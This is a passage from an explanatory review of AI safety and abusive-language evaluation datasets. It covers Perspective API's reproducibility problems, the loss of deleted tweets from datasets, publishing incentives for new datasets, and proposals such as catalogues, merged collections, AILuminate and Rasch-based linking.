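But the archive doesn't show how Perspective would have scored a text in 2019 unless somebody saved the score at the time. Each archived score has a date instead of a version number, so even the 2026 scores can't be matched to a known version of Perspective. The archive also can't supply scores for new texts. If a developer releases a model in 2027, nobody will be able to add it to HELM's old toxicity ranking, because Perspective won't have scored its answers.

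Moving to another service could create the same dependence. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. A commercial language model used as a judge poses a similar risk if its provider changes it without a new version number. Detoxify, a widely used open-source alternative, avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it also tends to treat swearing as toxic whatever the writer's intent.

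Hartmann and colleagues published identifiers and scores but not the texts, to respect the original datasets' licences and access rules. Anyone who wants to see the text behind a score has to get it from the original source. For some datasets, that source is a list of social media posts that may no longer exist.

### Posts that disappear

For years, Twitter's rules prevented researchers from publishing full collections of tweets. Many published the tweets' identification numbers and labels instead. Other researchers could use the numbers to download the tweets again, which is known as rehydration. Twitter doesn't supply tweets that users or moderators have removed, so the dataset shrinks over time and some labels no longer have a matching tweet.

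*The End of the Rehydration Era* (Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 English and German abusive-language datasets and found that eight contained only identification numbers. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found another eight like this. Assenmacher and colleagues also tried to download the tweets in 12 datasets, including some whose makers had shared the texts. The share of tweets still available varied widely between datasets, with a reported median of 69% for all tweets and 54% for harmful ones. However, the 12 figures for harmful tweets in their table have a median of about 60%.

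| Dataset | Harmful tweets still available | Other tweets still available |
|---|---|---|
| ElSherief and colleagues, hate speech | 32% | none in the dataset |
| Founta and colleagues, abusive and hateful tweets | 39% | 61% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racism and sexism | 50% | 64% |
| DeTox, offensive German tweets | 65% | 78% |
| MeTooMA, tweets about the MeToo movement | 78% | 78% |
| CMSB, sexism | 85% | 87% |

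The loss can be slow at first. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) tried to repeat Waseem and Hovy's results and found that only 4% to 5% of the hateful tweets had disappeared two years after publication. By the time of the later study, half were gone. By contrast, *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimated that about 25% of the tweets in its dataset were already inaccessible at publication.

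Disappearing posts would matter less if the remaining ones were a random sample. Fröhling, Weller and Assenmacher, in *Don't Look Away*, tried to download all the tweets from one hour in September 2022 and found 31% were unavailable after 196 days, so even ordinary collections lose many posts. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) followed 30 general datasets and found that the text of the remaining tweets was largely representative.

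In abusive-language datasets, harmful tweets disappear faster than the rest. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports that a new download of Founta's tweets recovered 12,357 of 31,985 abusive tweets and 37,091 of 67,814 others, which reduced the abusive share from 32% to 25%. That change alone would lower the F1 of a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate from 84 to 82, if the missing tweets were no easier or harder to classify than the rest. If moderators removed the most blatant abuse first, the remaining tweets would also be harder to classify. Only 8,018 of the recovered tweets came with the preceding conversation, which the researchers needed to study the tweets in context.

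Two teams that download the same list at different times can also get different datasets. Assenmacher and colleagues downloaded the same list in early 2022 and again in March 2023. By the second download, 11,859 tweets had disappeared and 5,343 missing ones had returned, possibly because Twitter had reinstated suspended accounts. A later team can't reconstruct either version unless the team that made it recorded exactly which tweets it used.

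The price of access can limit who gets to download the posts that haven't been deleted. Researchers could once download up to ten million tweets a month for free. Assenmacher and colleagues calculated that, under the plan Twitter introduced in 2023, downloading all the abusive-language datasets shared only as tweet IDs would cost $4,500 and take 45 months, at 10,000 tweets a month. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that the company, now called X, has since dropped flat-rate plans for most users. X now charges for each post and allows up to three million a month, so the same download would no longer take years, but it would still cost money and fewer of the posts would be left.

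Publishing the full texts would prevent this loss, and some teams do so. Davidson's dataset of tweets is still complete for this reason, which may help explain why researchers still use it. But publishing can also preserve posts that people deleted because they regretted them or feared harassment, and European privacy law gives people some right to have their data erased. As a compromise, teams can supply the texts on request, though this works only while someone still has the files and answers email. When Assenmacher and colleagues asked the makers of 14 abusive-language datasets for data, 11 replied and provided it within days.

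*Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) shows how missing posts can change a conclusion. Küpfer first sampled tweets from 16 datasets used in political science papers. On average, 78% of the tweets were still available in ordinary datasets, but only 36% in datasets on sensitive subjects such as hate speech, terrorism and disinformation. Only six datasets were in the sensitive group, so its average is imprecise, but the gap is large and the two groups were equally old on average.

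Küpfer tried to repeat a study by Kim of violent tweets around the 2020 US election. Only 35,552 of the 215,923 tweets, or 16.5%, were still available in November 2022. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind more than half of the original tweets, and most of the other missing tweets were unavailable because users had deleted them or had closed or locked their accounts. Kim had found that violent tweets targeted female politicians more than male ones, after accounting for party, office and number of followers. In the remaining tweets, the estimated difference was close to zero.

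The missing tweets probably explain the change. When Küpfer resampled the remaining tweets to restore the original proportions by gender and party, the estimate no longer differed significantly from Kim's, although it was much less precise. His result therefore gives little reason to doubt what Kim found in the full dataset. Yet FORRT's *Violent political rhetoric on Twitter*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists his attempt as the only replication of Kim's study and records the outcome as "failed".

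## Why researchers keep publishing new datasets

When half of the hateful tweets in a dataset have disappeared, a research group has a good reason to collect new ones. But researchers also publish new datasets on subjects for which usable ones already exist. One explanation is that academic publishing encourages this. The argument has four premises:

1. A new dataset earns its makers more credit than reusing or maintaining an old one.
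2. Researchers respond by making new datasets.
3. This produces many datasets that overlap in subject but have incompatible definitions, labels or scoring.
4. The overlap prevents results from building on one another.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. For instance, researchers might get more credit for new datasets but make them mainly because the old ones are in the wrong language.

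### How much credit dataset work earns

Interview studies suggest that people in AI value data work less than model work. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues call data the most undervalued part of AI. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa about AI for uses such as health and conservation. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), a dataset maker calls data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". The same study reports that few venues prioritize datasets, which discourages people from keeping them stable and available.

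These findings explain the neglect of old datasets better than they explain the large number of new ones. They compare data work with model work, whereas the first premise compares new datasets with old ones. If all data work earned little credit, researchers who wanted credit would build models instead of working on datasets.

Two position papers come closer to the premise. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, says that machine learning researchers rarely publish re-implementations and comparisons of existing methods because novel methods are much more likely to be accepted. Hartmann and colleagues write that past efforts to build shared moderation tools stalled because such work "counts as service labour", meaning work that a field needs but does not reward as research. They add that grants end before the need for maintenance does, and that funders, conference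 committees and tenure committees all help decide what counts as research. Both papers argue from experience and earlier literature, and neither measures, for example, how hiring committees treat candidates who have spent years repairing other people's datasets.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because this work often didn't fit among papers on algorithms. A year earlier, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) had called for the field to recognise and reward papers about data. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track accepted 174 of 484 submissions, or 36%, in its first year. By 2024 the rate was 25.3%, almost the same as the main conference's 25.8%.

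NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted to the track in 2025 introduced new datasets. This may reflect a strong preference for new data, but it also depends on how many submissions introduced new datasets. The track received 1,995 submissions and accepted 497, a total given in *Croissant Baker* (2026). The table shows what the 84% would mean for different shares of new datasets among the submissions.

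| Assumed share of submissions with new datasets | Acceptance rate for new datasets | Acceptance rate for other papers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 13% |
| 84% | 25% | 25% |
| 95% | 22% | 80% |

In the first case, reviewers would have favoured new datasets, while in the last, an audit of an old dataset would have had by far the better chance of acceptance. The 84% shows what the track published, but testing the premise would require the acceptance rates for both kinds of paper.

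Narrow new datasets appear to be easy to defend in review. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) says that a dataset is less likely than a method to be technically incorrect, and that one filling a gap in a small research area may be as valuable as one on a well-established problem. Both points are reasonable, but they leave reviewers few grounds for calling a carefully made dataset unnecessary.

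Researchers can also get a paper out of examining an old benchmark, at least when they find fault with it. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) classified 191 papers from the tracks where two large conferences publish arguments about the field. Critiques of existing benchmarks were the second most common type, with 44 papers, while only three papers released a dataset. Answering users' questions and fixing file paths doesn't produce either kind of paper.

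### Whether researchers respond to the credit

If the NeurIPS track had drawn researchers into making datasets, submissions should have grown soon after it opened. The table shows submissions alongside the number of open safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues found for each year.

| Year | Submissions to the NeurIPS track | New safety datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 16 |
| 2022 | 447 | 17 |
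| 2023 | 987 | 43 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 59 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | not covered |

NeurIPS later described submissions as doubling every year through 2024, but its own figures show a drop from 2021 to 2022. Both columns were nearly flat until 2022 and more than doubled in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The timing fits a response to new models better than a response to the new track. Incentives may still have played a part, because researchers may need more than a year to build a dataset, and because they get more credit for being first to test chatbots when interest in them suddenly rises.

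The track can't explain most of the abusive-language datasets, because they appeared before it existed. This is true of those in the 2020 review by Vidgen and Derczynski, and must be true of most of those that Yu, Sen and colleagues found up to March 2022. The dates aren't evidence against incentives in general, because the datasets' makers could publish elsewhere.

The track's documentation rules are better evidence that researchers respond to what a venue demands. In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring a description of each dataset in Croissant, a machine-readable format. *Croissant Baker* could retrieve such a file for 426 of the 497 accepted papers (86%), and for 152 of the 165 papers on language. NeurIPS did not require the format's extension for recording biases and sensitive content that year, and very few submissions used it. Effort also mattered, since the main hosting sites generate the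 basic file automatically but authors have to fill in the extension themselves.

Dataset creators' stated aims are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues sorted the goals given for 135 abusive-language datasets into eight categories.

| Stated goal | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Supporting automation or model development | 39 |
| Promoting research, new directions or underrepresented languages | 34 |
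| Addressing research gaps and challenges | 28 |
| Benchmarking | 20 |
| Generating insights | 16 |
| Presenting new datasets and resources | 11 |
| Providing finer-grained labels | 10 |
| Enabling comparison studies | 3 |

The counts add up to 161, so some datasets must have more than one goal. Wang and colleagues inferred some of the goals from context. Only three datasets, about 2% of the total, were made for comparison studies. Counting only these three somewhat understates the interest in comparison, because the 20 datasets made for benchmarking also help people compare systems. Still, few teams said that they wanted to make results from different studies comparable.

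Stated goals can differ from motives, though. Researchers don't mention in an introduction that they needed a publication before their funding ended. A team that wants to help speakers of a neglected language and a team that wants an easy paper would both write that they are addressing a research gap, and reviewers would expect both to say so. The coding is therefore compatible with the incentive argument but can't confirm it.

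Other fields share safety research's publishing system but not its subject, which makes them a useful comparison. *LAND* (2026) counts at least 423 public datasets for neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware and sensors modelled on the brain. Their number has grown almost exponentially since 2021, despite a marked drop in new ones in 2025. Across AI more broadly, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that benchmark papers make up a rising share of its sample, particularly after 2022. Growth in the total number of AI papers can't explain a rising share. Disputes over the meaning of hate speech can't explain either trend, so there is probably a more general cause than the difficulties of safety research.

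But the same publishing system also produces a lot of reuse. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers that used open data to study how people learn. Of their 172 datasets, 116 (67%) had already appeared elsewhere. Two winners of a dataset prize were among the most used, with six papers each, but another winner was used only once, so a prize doesn't guarantee that a dataset will be widely used. In computer vision, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has long been the most widely used of the older datasets. Researchers with a new method benefit from testing it on a familiar dataset because reviewers can then compare it with earlier methods. They seem to have less incentive to correct and maintain old datasets than to use them.

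Making a dataset also takes less work than it used to, which could increase the number of datasets even if the rewards stayed the same. A group that once spent months writing prompts can now have a language model generate hundreds in an afternoon. Scientific publishing as a whole has the same problem with volume. In October 2026 arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap and reports that monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October,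 the first month under the limit.

The limit applies to every subject on the site and is not specific to safety datasets. It restricts how many papers a person submits, not what kind. A researcher limited to two submissions a month has a reason to combine thin papers, but no particular reason to repair an old dataset instead of making a new one.

### From new datasets to incompatible ones

A demand for novelty could make datasets less compatible. Suppose a group wants to publish a dataset of hateful remarks about islanders, and a similar one about mountain villagers already exists. Reviewers will ask what is new. The group could add a category called "regional contempt" or replace the yes-or-no label with a five-point scale. Either change would help it answer the reviewers but could also make the two datasets harder to combine.

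A new dataset can still be compatible with older ones. If its makers keep the old label "hateful" and divide it into insults, threats and stereotypes, a later user can merge the three back into one. The ten datasets that Wang and colleagues list as providing finer-grained labels could have worked this way, but only if their makers kept the older boundary between hateful and harmless posts.

Much of the incompatibility between datasets is also unintended. Davidson's crowd workers departed from the written definition, and annotators in Kern and colleagues' study gave different labels when the questions appeared on different screens. Two teams that cared only about comparability could make the same mistakes.

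Weak checking lets such problems through. NeurIPS surveyed 155 of the track's reviewers in 2025 and found that 11% had relied on the papers alone, without directly inspecting the datasets. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS dataset papers were fairly similar in practices such as providing annotation guidelines and checking quality. It takes this as a sign that the conference's policy works even on papers it rejects, but the same pattern would also appear if reviewers gave no extra credit for careful labelling.

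The fourth premise, that overlap between datasets keeps knowledge from accumulating, is the weakest as it stands. Overlap lets researchers check one test against another and pool data, as HIPPO did. It does harm mainly when nobody recorded how the datasets differ.

The premise is more defensible if it is about researchers' time. A group that spends a year on a new dataset can't spend that year relabelling HateXplain or updating a benchmark's code, and most of the repositories in Solanke's catalogue are stale. Even perfectly documented new datasets would take up this time. How much maintenance is lost depends on what the researchers would have done otherwise. Some would have maintained old datasets, but others would have built another classifier.

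### Other reasons to make a new dataset

Several needs could lead researchers to make new datasets even if publishing gave them no reward for it.

The most obvious reason for publishing new datasets is that new kinds of model need different tests. The text openings in RealToxicityPrompts don't suit chatbots, and chatbot prompts don't show what an agent might do with access to someone's email. Researchers also need new data to cover new harms, since a dataset from 2018 could not contain the prejudice against East Asians that spread during the pandemic.

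Part of the growth comes from datasets for languages that had none. Wang and colleagues found datasets even for mixtures such as Hinglish, which combines Hindi and English. But if filling these gaps were the main cause, English should make up a shrinking share of new datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found that English was becoming less dominant, but Wang and colleagues found no such decline. They think the results may differ because of search scope and method. At least on Wang and colleagues' figures, researchers kept making English datasets in about the same proportion as before, even though English already had far more than any other language.

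Public tests also become less reliable as their prompts leak into training data. Researchers then need to replace the prompts, and the updated test can look like one more dataset in a catalogue.

Some teams can't reuse existing datasets because they can't get them or aren't clearly allowed to use them. Wang and colleagues name four papers whose datasets were withheld for fear of misuse and three whose datasets came with restrictions on use. NeurIPS also found that 11.9% of submissions in the first round of its 2025 track lacked licence information.

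Incentives may cause some of these obstacles. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine learning papers in social computing and found that only eight of about 74 with newly labelled data linked to the dataset. It suggests that authors may hold on to data until they have published as many papers as they can. If this guess about motives is right, other researchers have to build new datasets because they can't get the existing ones.

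Finally, organisations follow different policies. Wang and colleagues found several datasets with millions of comments labelled with the host site's moderation decisions. Those labels reflect one site's rules, so a newspaper that allows swearing can't simply adopt the labels of one that deletes it.

Companies are a good check on these explanations, because a safety team can't publish prompts it keeps secret. Many developers still build secret test sets, evidently for practical reasons such as fitting them to their own policies or keeping the prompts out of training data. They may also prefer tests that outsiders can't use to embarrass them. Fragmentation can therefore happen without publication credit, though the credit may well add to it.

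### How to tell the explanations apart

The rival explanations predict different things about what new datasets contain and when they appear.

| Explanation | What would favour it over publication incentives |
|---|---|
| New kinds of model | New datasets test behaviour that older ones can't |
| New harms | They cover groups, events or dangers missing from older ones |
| Missing languages | English makes up a shrinking share |
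| Leaked tests | Makers replace the prompts but keep the old definitions and scoring |
| Limits on reuse | Makers tried to get older data and failed, or had no licence to use it |
| Differing policies | Differences in labels follow differences in written rules |

A team that only wants to replace leaked prompts (see the row on leaked tests) has good reason to keep the old categories and judge, because its results will then be comparable with earlier ones. If it changes the prompts, categories and judge all at once, leakage can't be the only reason for the new dataset.

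Researchers could apply these tests to a random sample of recent datasets by finding the closest older dataset for each and asking whether the new team could have used it. Suppose 60 of 100 new datasets met a need that no available dataset met. Incentives might still have influenced those 60, but the unmet need would be enough to explain them. The other 40 would be the best candidates for the incentive account, although some of their makers may not have known about the older work. Asking the makers which datasets they had considered and rejected would help identify those cases.

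Changing what researchers are rewarded for would be a more direct test, and NeurIPS recently made such a change. For 2026, it renamed its datasets track "Evaluations & Datasets" and made the study of evaluation itself a central aim. The call for papers invites reproductions, negative results and refinements of existing tests. New datasets are still welcome, but authors must explain what claims a dataset can support and the limits of those claims. Under the reviewing guidelines, "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own", and analysing existing benchmarks can count as original work.

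Other venues still invite new datasets. ECCV, a computer vision conference, lets authors choose a category for papers whose main contribution is a new dataset or benchmark. The Neurosymbolic AI Journal, which covers systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, describes novel benchmarks in one call as "of primary interest", though it also welcomes established ones that yield new findings.

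If researchers respond to credit, new datasets should make up a smaller share of submissions to NeurIPS over the next few years, while their share at venues with unchanged rules stays about the same. The 2026 figures alone would be a weak test, because many authors had probably started their datasets before they saw the new rules. Authors could also keep making the same datasets and add a page about the claims those datasets support, so someone would have to read the papers as well as count them.

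## Proposals for consolidating datasets, and their costs

Even if conferences stopped rewarding new datasets, researchers would still have several hundred old ones with incompatible labels and scores. Some proposals would only list these datasets in one place, while others would replace many of them with a single test. In general, the more a proposal unifies the datasets, the easier it is to compare results, but the more damage a mistake in the shared part can do.

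### Catalogues and documentation

A catalogue lists existing datasets without changing them. Röttger and colleagues launched SafetyPrompts.com, the public version of their review, in January 2024 with 44 datasets. For the review, two researchers checked each candidate, and the team recorded 23 facts about each of the 144 datasets it accepted, including how it was made and where to download it. A group planning to write privacy prompts can find out in minutes whether somebody else already has. The Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue, which grew out of Vidgen and Derczynski's review, does the same for abusive-language datasets.

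These catalogues have clearly helped researchers who study datasets, including Wang et al. and Desai et al., who drew on them. There is less evidence that they prevent duplication. Researchers published more safety datasets in 2024, the year SafetyPrompts.com appeared, than in any earlier year, although many of those projects were probably already under way when the site launched.

A catalogue can also list two incompatible tests under one heading. Solanke therefore proposes that every benchmark come with a metric registry, a standard record of what each score means. For the invented privacy test, the record would show that 7% is the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, that the group tried each prompt once, and which judge it used. Solanke also wants audits of any set of benchmarks used to support claims about a deployed system, to check for tests that repeat each other, metrics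 that don't match, poor maintenance and missing languages. Many sets would have gaps in language coverage, since 165 of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue are only in English.

Quality checklists work in a similar way. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 recommended practices and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. A checklist takes little effort, but it mostly covers what outsiders can see. Davidson's team could have met a requirement to publish a definition, even though its crowd workers departed from that definition.

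Documentation shows how datasets differ but doesn't remove the differences. That is enough for people who think hate speech has no single correct definition, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which of two classifiers is better.

### Merged collections

Merging puts many datasets into one file with a common set of labels. According to *From Specialization to Generalization*, a 2024 collection called MetaHate combines 36 English datasets and reduces every label to hateful or not hateful. The two-way label is convenient, but it no longer shows whether annotators called a tweet hateful or merely offensive.

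HIPPO instead kept the original labels of its 36 datasets. It removed 25,147 duplicate entries, or 3.7% of the total. When a post appeared in two datasets and only one called it hateful or offensive, HIPPO kept the hateful or offensive label. Only 75 posts had such conflicting labels, but this is little evidence of how well the datasets agree, because a post can't have conflicting labels unless it appears in two datasets.

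Keeping the original labels doesn't make them compatible. Three of the datasets used to test HIPPO have labels for whether an abusive post has a specific target. The table gives their results from the tests that left one dataset out of training.

| Dataset left out | Share of its posts labelled as targeted | Score without training | Score after training on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 51% | 33.3 | 29.3 |
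| HASOC 2019 | 85% | 63.4 | 44.0 |
| OffensEval 2020 | 88% | 72.8 | 66.2 |

The HatEval scores also cover a second question. In each case, the model got worse even though its training data included the two other datasets that ask about targets. The researchers suspect that the guidelines differed or that the teams collected posts differently. Someone who mapped labels by name would have put all three datasets in the same column and missed the problem.

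Merged collections can still produce better classifiers, as HIPPO's overall results show. They are much less useful for making old results comparable, because the people merging them rarely know how the original annotators decided which label to apply. The checklist in *xList-Hate* avoids mapping labels, but a model fills it in, and that model's mistakes affect every dataset.

### Shared software and common formats

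An evaluation harness is a program that stores many benchmarks as tasks, each with its prompts and scoring rule, and runs any of them on a chosen model. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, maintains a widely used one. Hartmann and colleagues explain that each task has a version number, and that contributors raise it, record the date and describe the change whenever they make new results incomparable with earlier ones. If one paper reports a score on version 1 of the privacy test and another reports a score on version 2, readers know not to compare them, whereas users of Perspective API never had such a warning.

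A harness also spreads the cost of maintenance. After a change like the one to OpenAI's Python library, one repair can fix many tasks.

However, a version number covers only what is in the task. If the task uses a company's model to judge responses, the scores can change when the company updates that model, even though the version number stays the same. The harness also has to record how the tested model was set up, including any system message. It does not correct flaws in a test's design.

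In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford went further by combining five existing benchmarks into a fixed suite and running it themselves, initially on 24 models. Stewart and colleagues later used the published results to find the problem with HarmBench's copyright questions. But models already pass most items in the suite's other refusal tests, so even a well-run suite eventually needs replacing.

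In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues made 26 benchmarks fit together by converting the tests themselves into 809 metrics. Each metric describes one behaviour, labelled as good or bad for the user. A language model judges every metric from simulated conversations. The study covered ten models with 48,540 conversations, or six conversations per metric for each model.

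The 809 results are easier to compare than results from 26 separate programs. But a score from a simulated conversation can't be compared with scores earlier papers reported on the original benchmark. The common judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, and because the 26 parts share this judge, its errors could affect all of them. Model rankings also changed with the weight given to each part, and using a common format doesn't determine what those weights should be.

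### AILuminate and Dynabench

The most ambitious proposals give a permanent organisation responsibility for a common benchmark. MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes people from universities and from small and large companies, does this with AILuminate, the successor to its v0.5 safety benchmark. Version 1.0, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), tests how chatbots respond to single prompts in 12 categories of hazard.

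| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice on health, law, money or elections |

Users of the standard can leave out a contextual category when it doesn't suit the product.

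MLCommons paid three suppliers to write most of the 24,000 English prompts. It split the prompts evenly between a practice set for developers and a secret official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts ask openly for harmful help, and others use a simple trick, such as claiming that the user is a safety researcher. Several language models judge the responses, and MLCommons also keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts.

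The grade depends mainly on a ratio:

ratio = system's share of violating responses / reference system's share

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column is based on the assumption that 2% of the reference's responses break the rules.

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses in this example |
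|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6% or more |

AILuminate lets readers compare competing models, which the developers' own reports rarely allowed. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro "Good" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Very Good" on the same test. The models date from 2024, so the grades are weak evidence about current ones.

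The grades are less suitable for following progress over time. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve, which will raise the standard. If the reference's rate fell from 2% to 1%, an unchanged system with a rate of 2.5% would drop from "Good" to "Fair". A moving standard makes sense for a buyer choosing among this year's products, but a historian of AI safety would need the percentages behind the grades, measured with the same prompts and judges.

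Errors by the judges also affect the ratio. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. Equal errors don't cancel out in a ratio, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors matter much less because the reference system faces the same judges. If the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of harmless responses, a system with a true rate of 0.5%, compared with 1% for the reference, should have a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of "Very Good". The measured rates would be about 2.5% and 3%, which gives a ratio of 0.84 and a grade of "Good". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the range of error can span several grades.

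MLCommons (2025) added French to AILuminate in version 1.1, released that February. The Chinese version on MLCommons' results site is a demonstration numbered 0.5, with the systems' scores anonymised. MLCommons lists Hindi as in development. It has also extended AILuminate with a separate jailbreak benchmark that uses the same hazard categories.

MLCommons also took over Dynabench, a platform that began at Meta, in 2022. People on Dynabench write examples to fool a current model, and researchers use those examples to train and test better models. The invented hate posts that helped classifiers most in Khurana and colleagues' tests came from Dynabench. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API could have moved in the same way. Finding a new host solves only the immediate problem, because the host also has to keep paying for the work.

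### Putting separate datasets on one scale

Statistical linking lets researchers keep their own datasets and estimate how the labels relate to each other. It often uses the Rasch model from psychology, the same formula that Desai and colleagues fitted to benchmark answers:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − b)))

Here P is the probability of a "yes" to a question about a post, t is how hateful the post is, and b is how hateful a post must be for "yes" and "no" to be equally likely. A post at t = 1 has a 12% chance of a "yes" on a question with b = 3, such as whether the post calls for violence.

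Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used an extended version to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They collected 50,070 comments and asked annotators ten questions about each, on topics such as respect, insult, dehumanisation and genocide. The answers place each comment on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

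The extended model also estimates each annotator's threshold, a, and subtracts both a and b from t. Suppose a comment has t = 1 and a question has b = 0.5. An annotator with a threshold of 0 has a 62% chance of saying "yes", and one with a threshold of 1 has a 38% chance. Researchers can therefore expect some disagreement between them and learn about the annotators from it. This works only if annotators label some of the same comments. Each of the 11,143 annotators labelled 20 ordinary comments and six from a common reference set. Without the common comments, the researchers could not have told whether an annotator who often said "yes" had a low threshold or had received more hateful comments.

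Two datasets can share a scale in the same way. Suppose two teams ask the same three questions, and one estimates their difficulty on scale A and the other on scale B. The difficulties average 0.5 on A and −0.3 on B. Adding 0.8 to every value on B puts both datasets on scale A, so a post at 1.2 on B would be at 2.0 on A.

| Shared question | Scale A | Scale B, if linking works | Scale B, if it doesn't |
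|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post disrespectful? | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Is it insulting? | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Does it call for violence? | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In the third column, every question scores 0.8 lower than on scale A. The last column has the same average as the third, but its gaps from scale A are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. Adding 0.8 to its scores would move the mildest question too far and the most severe one not far enough, so the two teams' annotators must have understood the questions differently.

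Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found this in practice in *Rating the Raters*. They had nine language models answer the ten questions for up to 5,990 comments from the corpus, built a scale from the models' answers and linked it to the human scale using only the question about sentiment. The milder questions had similar spacing on both scales. The questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, because the models answered "yes" only for more extreme posts. The two scales still ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. A researcher could use the link to order posts from mild to severe, but not to claim that a model's "dehumanising" label means the same thing as a person's.

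Linking is also invalid when datasets measure different things, because adding a constant can't convert a score for one into a score for the other. *BenchMIRT*, a 2026 study from the Allen Institute for AI, analysed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. In WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the harmful ones mostly reflected safety and the harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning.

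Most existing datasets have no questions or posts in common, so somebody would have to create the overlap, which could be fairly cheap. Kennedy and colleagues paid annotators $7 for 26 comments, or about 27 cents per comment. At that rate, having three annotators label the same 200 posts under the guidelines of each of 20 datasets would cost about $3,200. The results would show how hateful a post has to be to count as hate speech under each dataset's guidelines. The larger obstacle is that many teams never published detailed guidelines, and new annotators may apply the available ones differently from the original annotators. For safety prompt datasets, researchers could create the overlap by running the same models on each test.

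### Ten requirements for a shared tool

Every approach needs someone to run the shared part. Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from the history of Perspective API. The first five in the table are technical, and the rest concern governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind every result, with a version others can cite |
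| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | The ability to consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate validation and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software, free of any vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
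| Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation rules open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition made with affected communities that preserves their disagreements |
| Accountability | Continuous audits, with published findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that the tool survives if one leaves |

They find that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, let users write their own definition of harm into the instructions. This helps when policies differ, but two groups that use the same model with different instructions are using different tools, and people rarely give instructions version numbers.

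Hartmann and colleagues leave two problems unsolved, the first of which is privacy. Judging whether the remark about lazy islanders is a joke among friends may require information about where the writer comes from and who is reading. Transparency adds to the problem because an outside auditor may also want to know the annotators' backgrounds. A tool that met both requirements would hold more personal data about people who are already targets of abuse.

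The other problem is paying for upkeep, because language changes and someone has to keep checking the tool long after a typical grant ends. Hartmann and colleagues call on three scholarly associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. They don't estimate the cost, which would depend on the number of languages and who hosts the tool.

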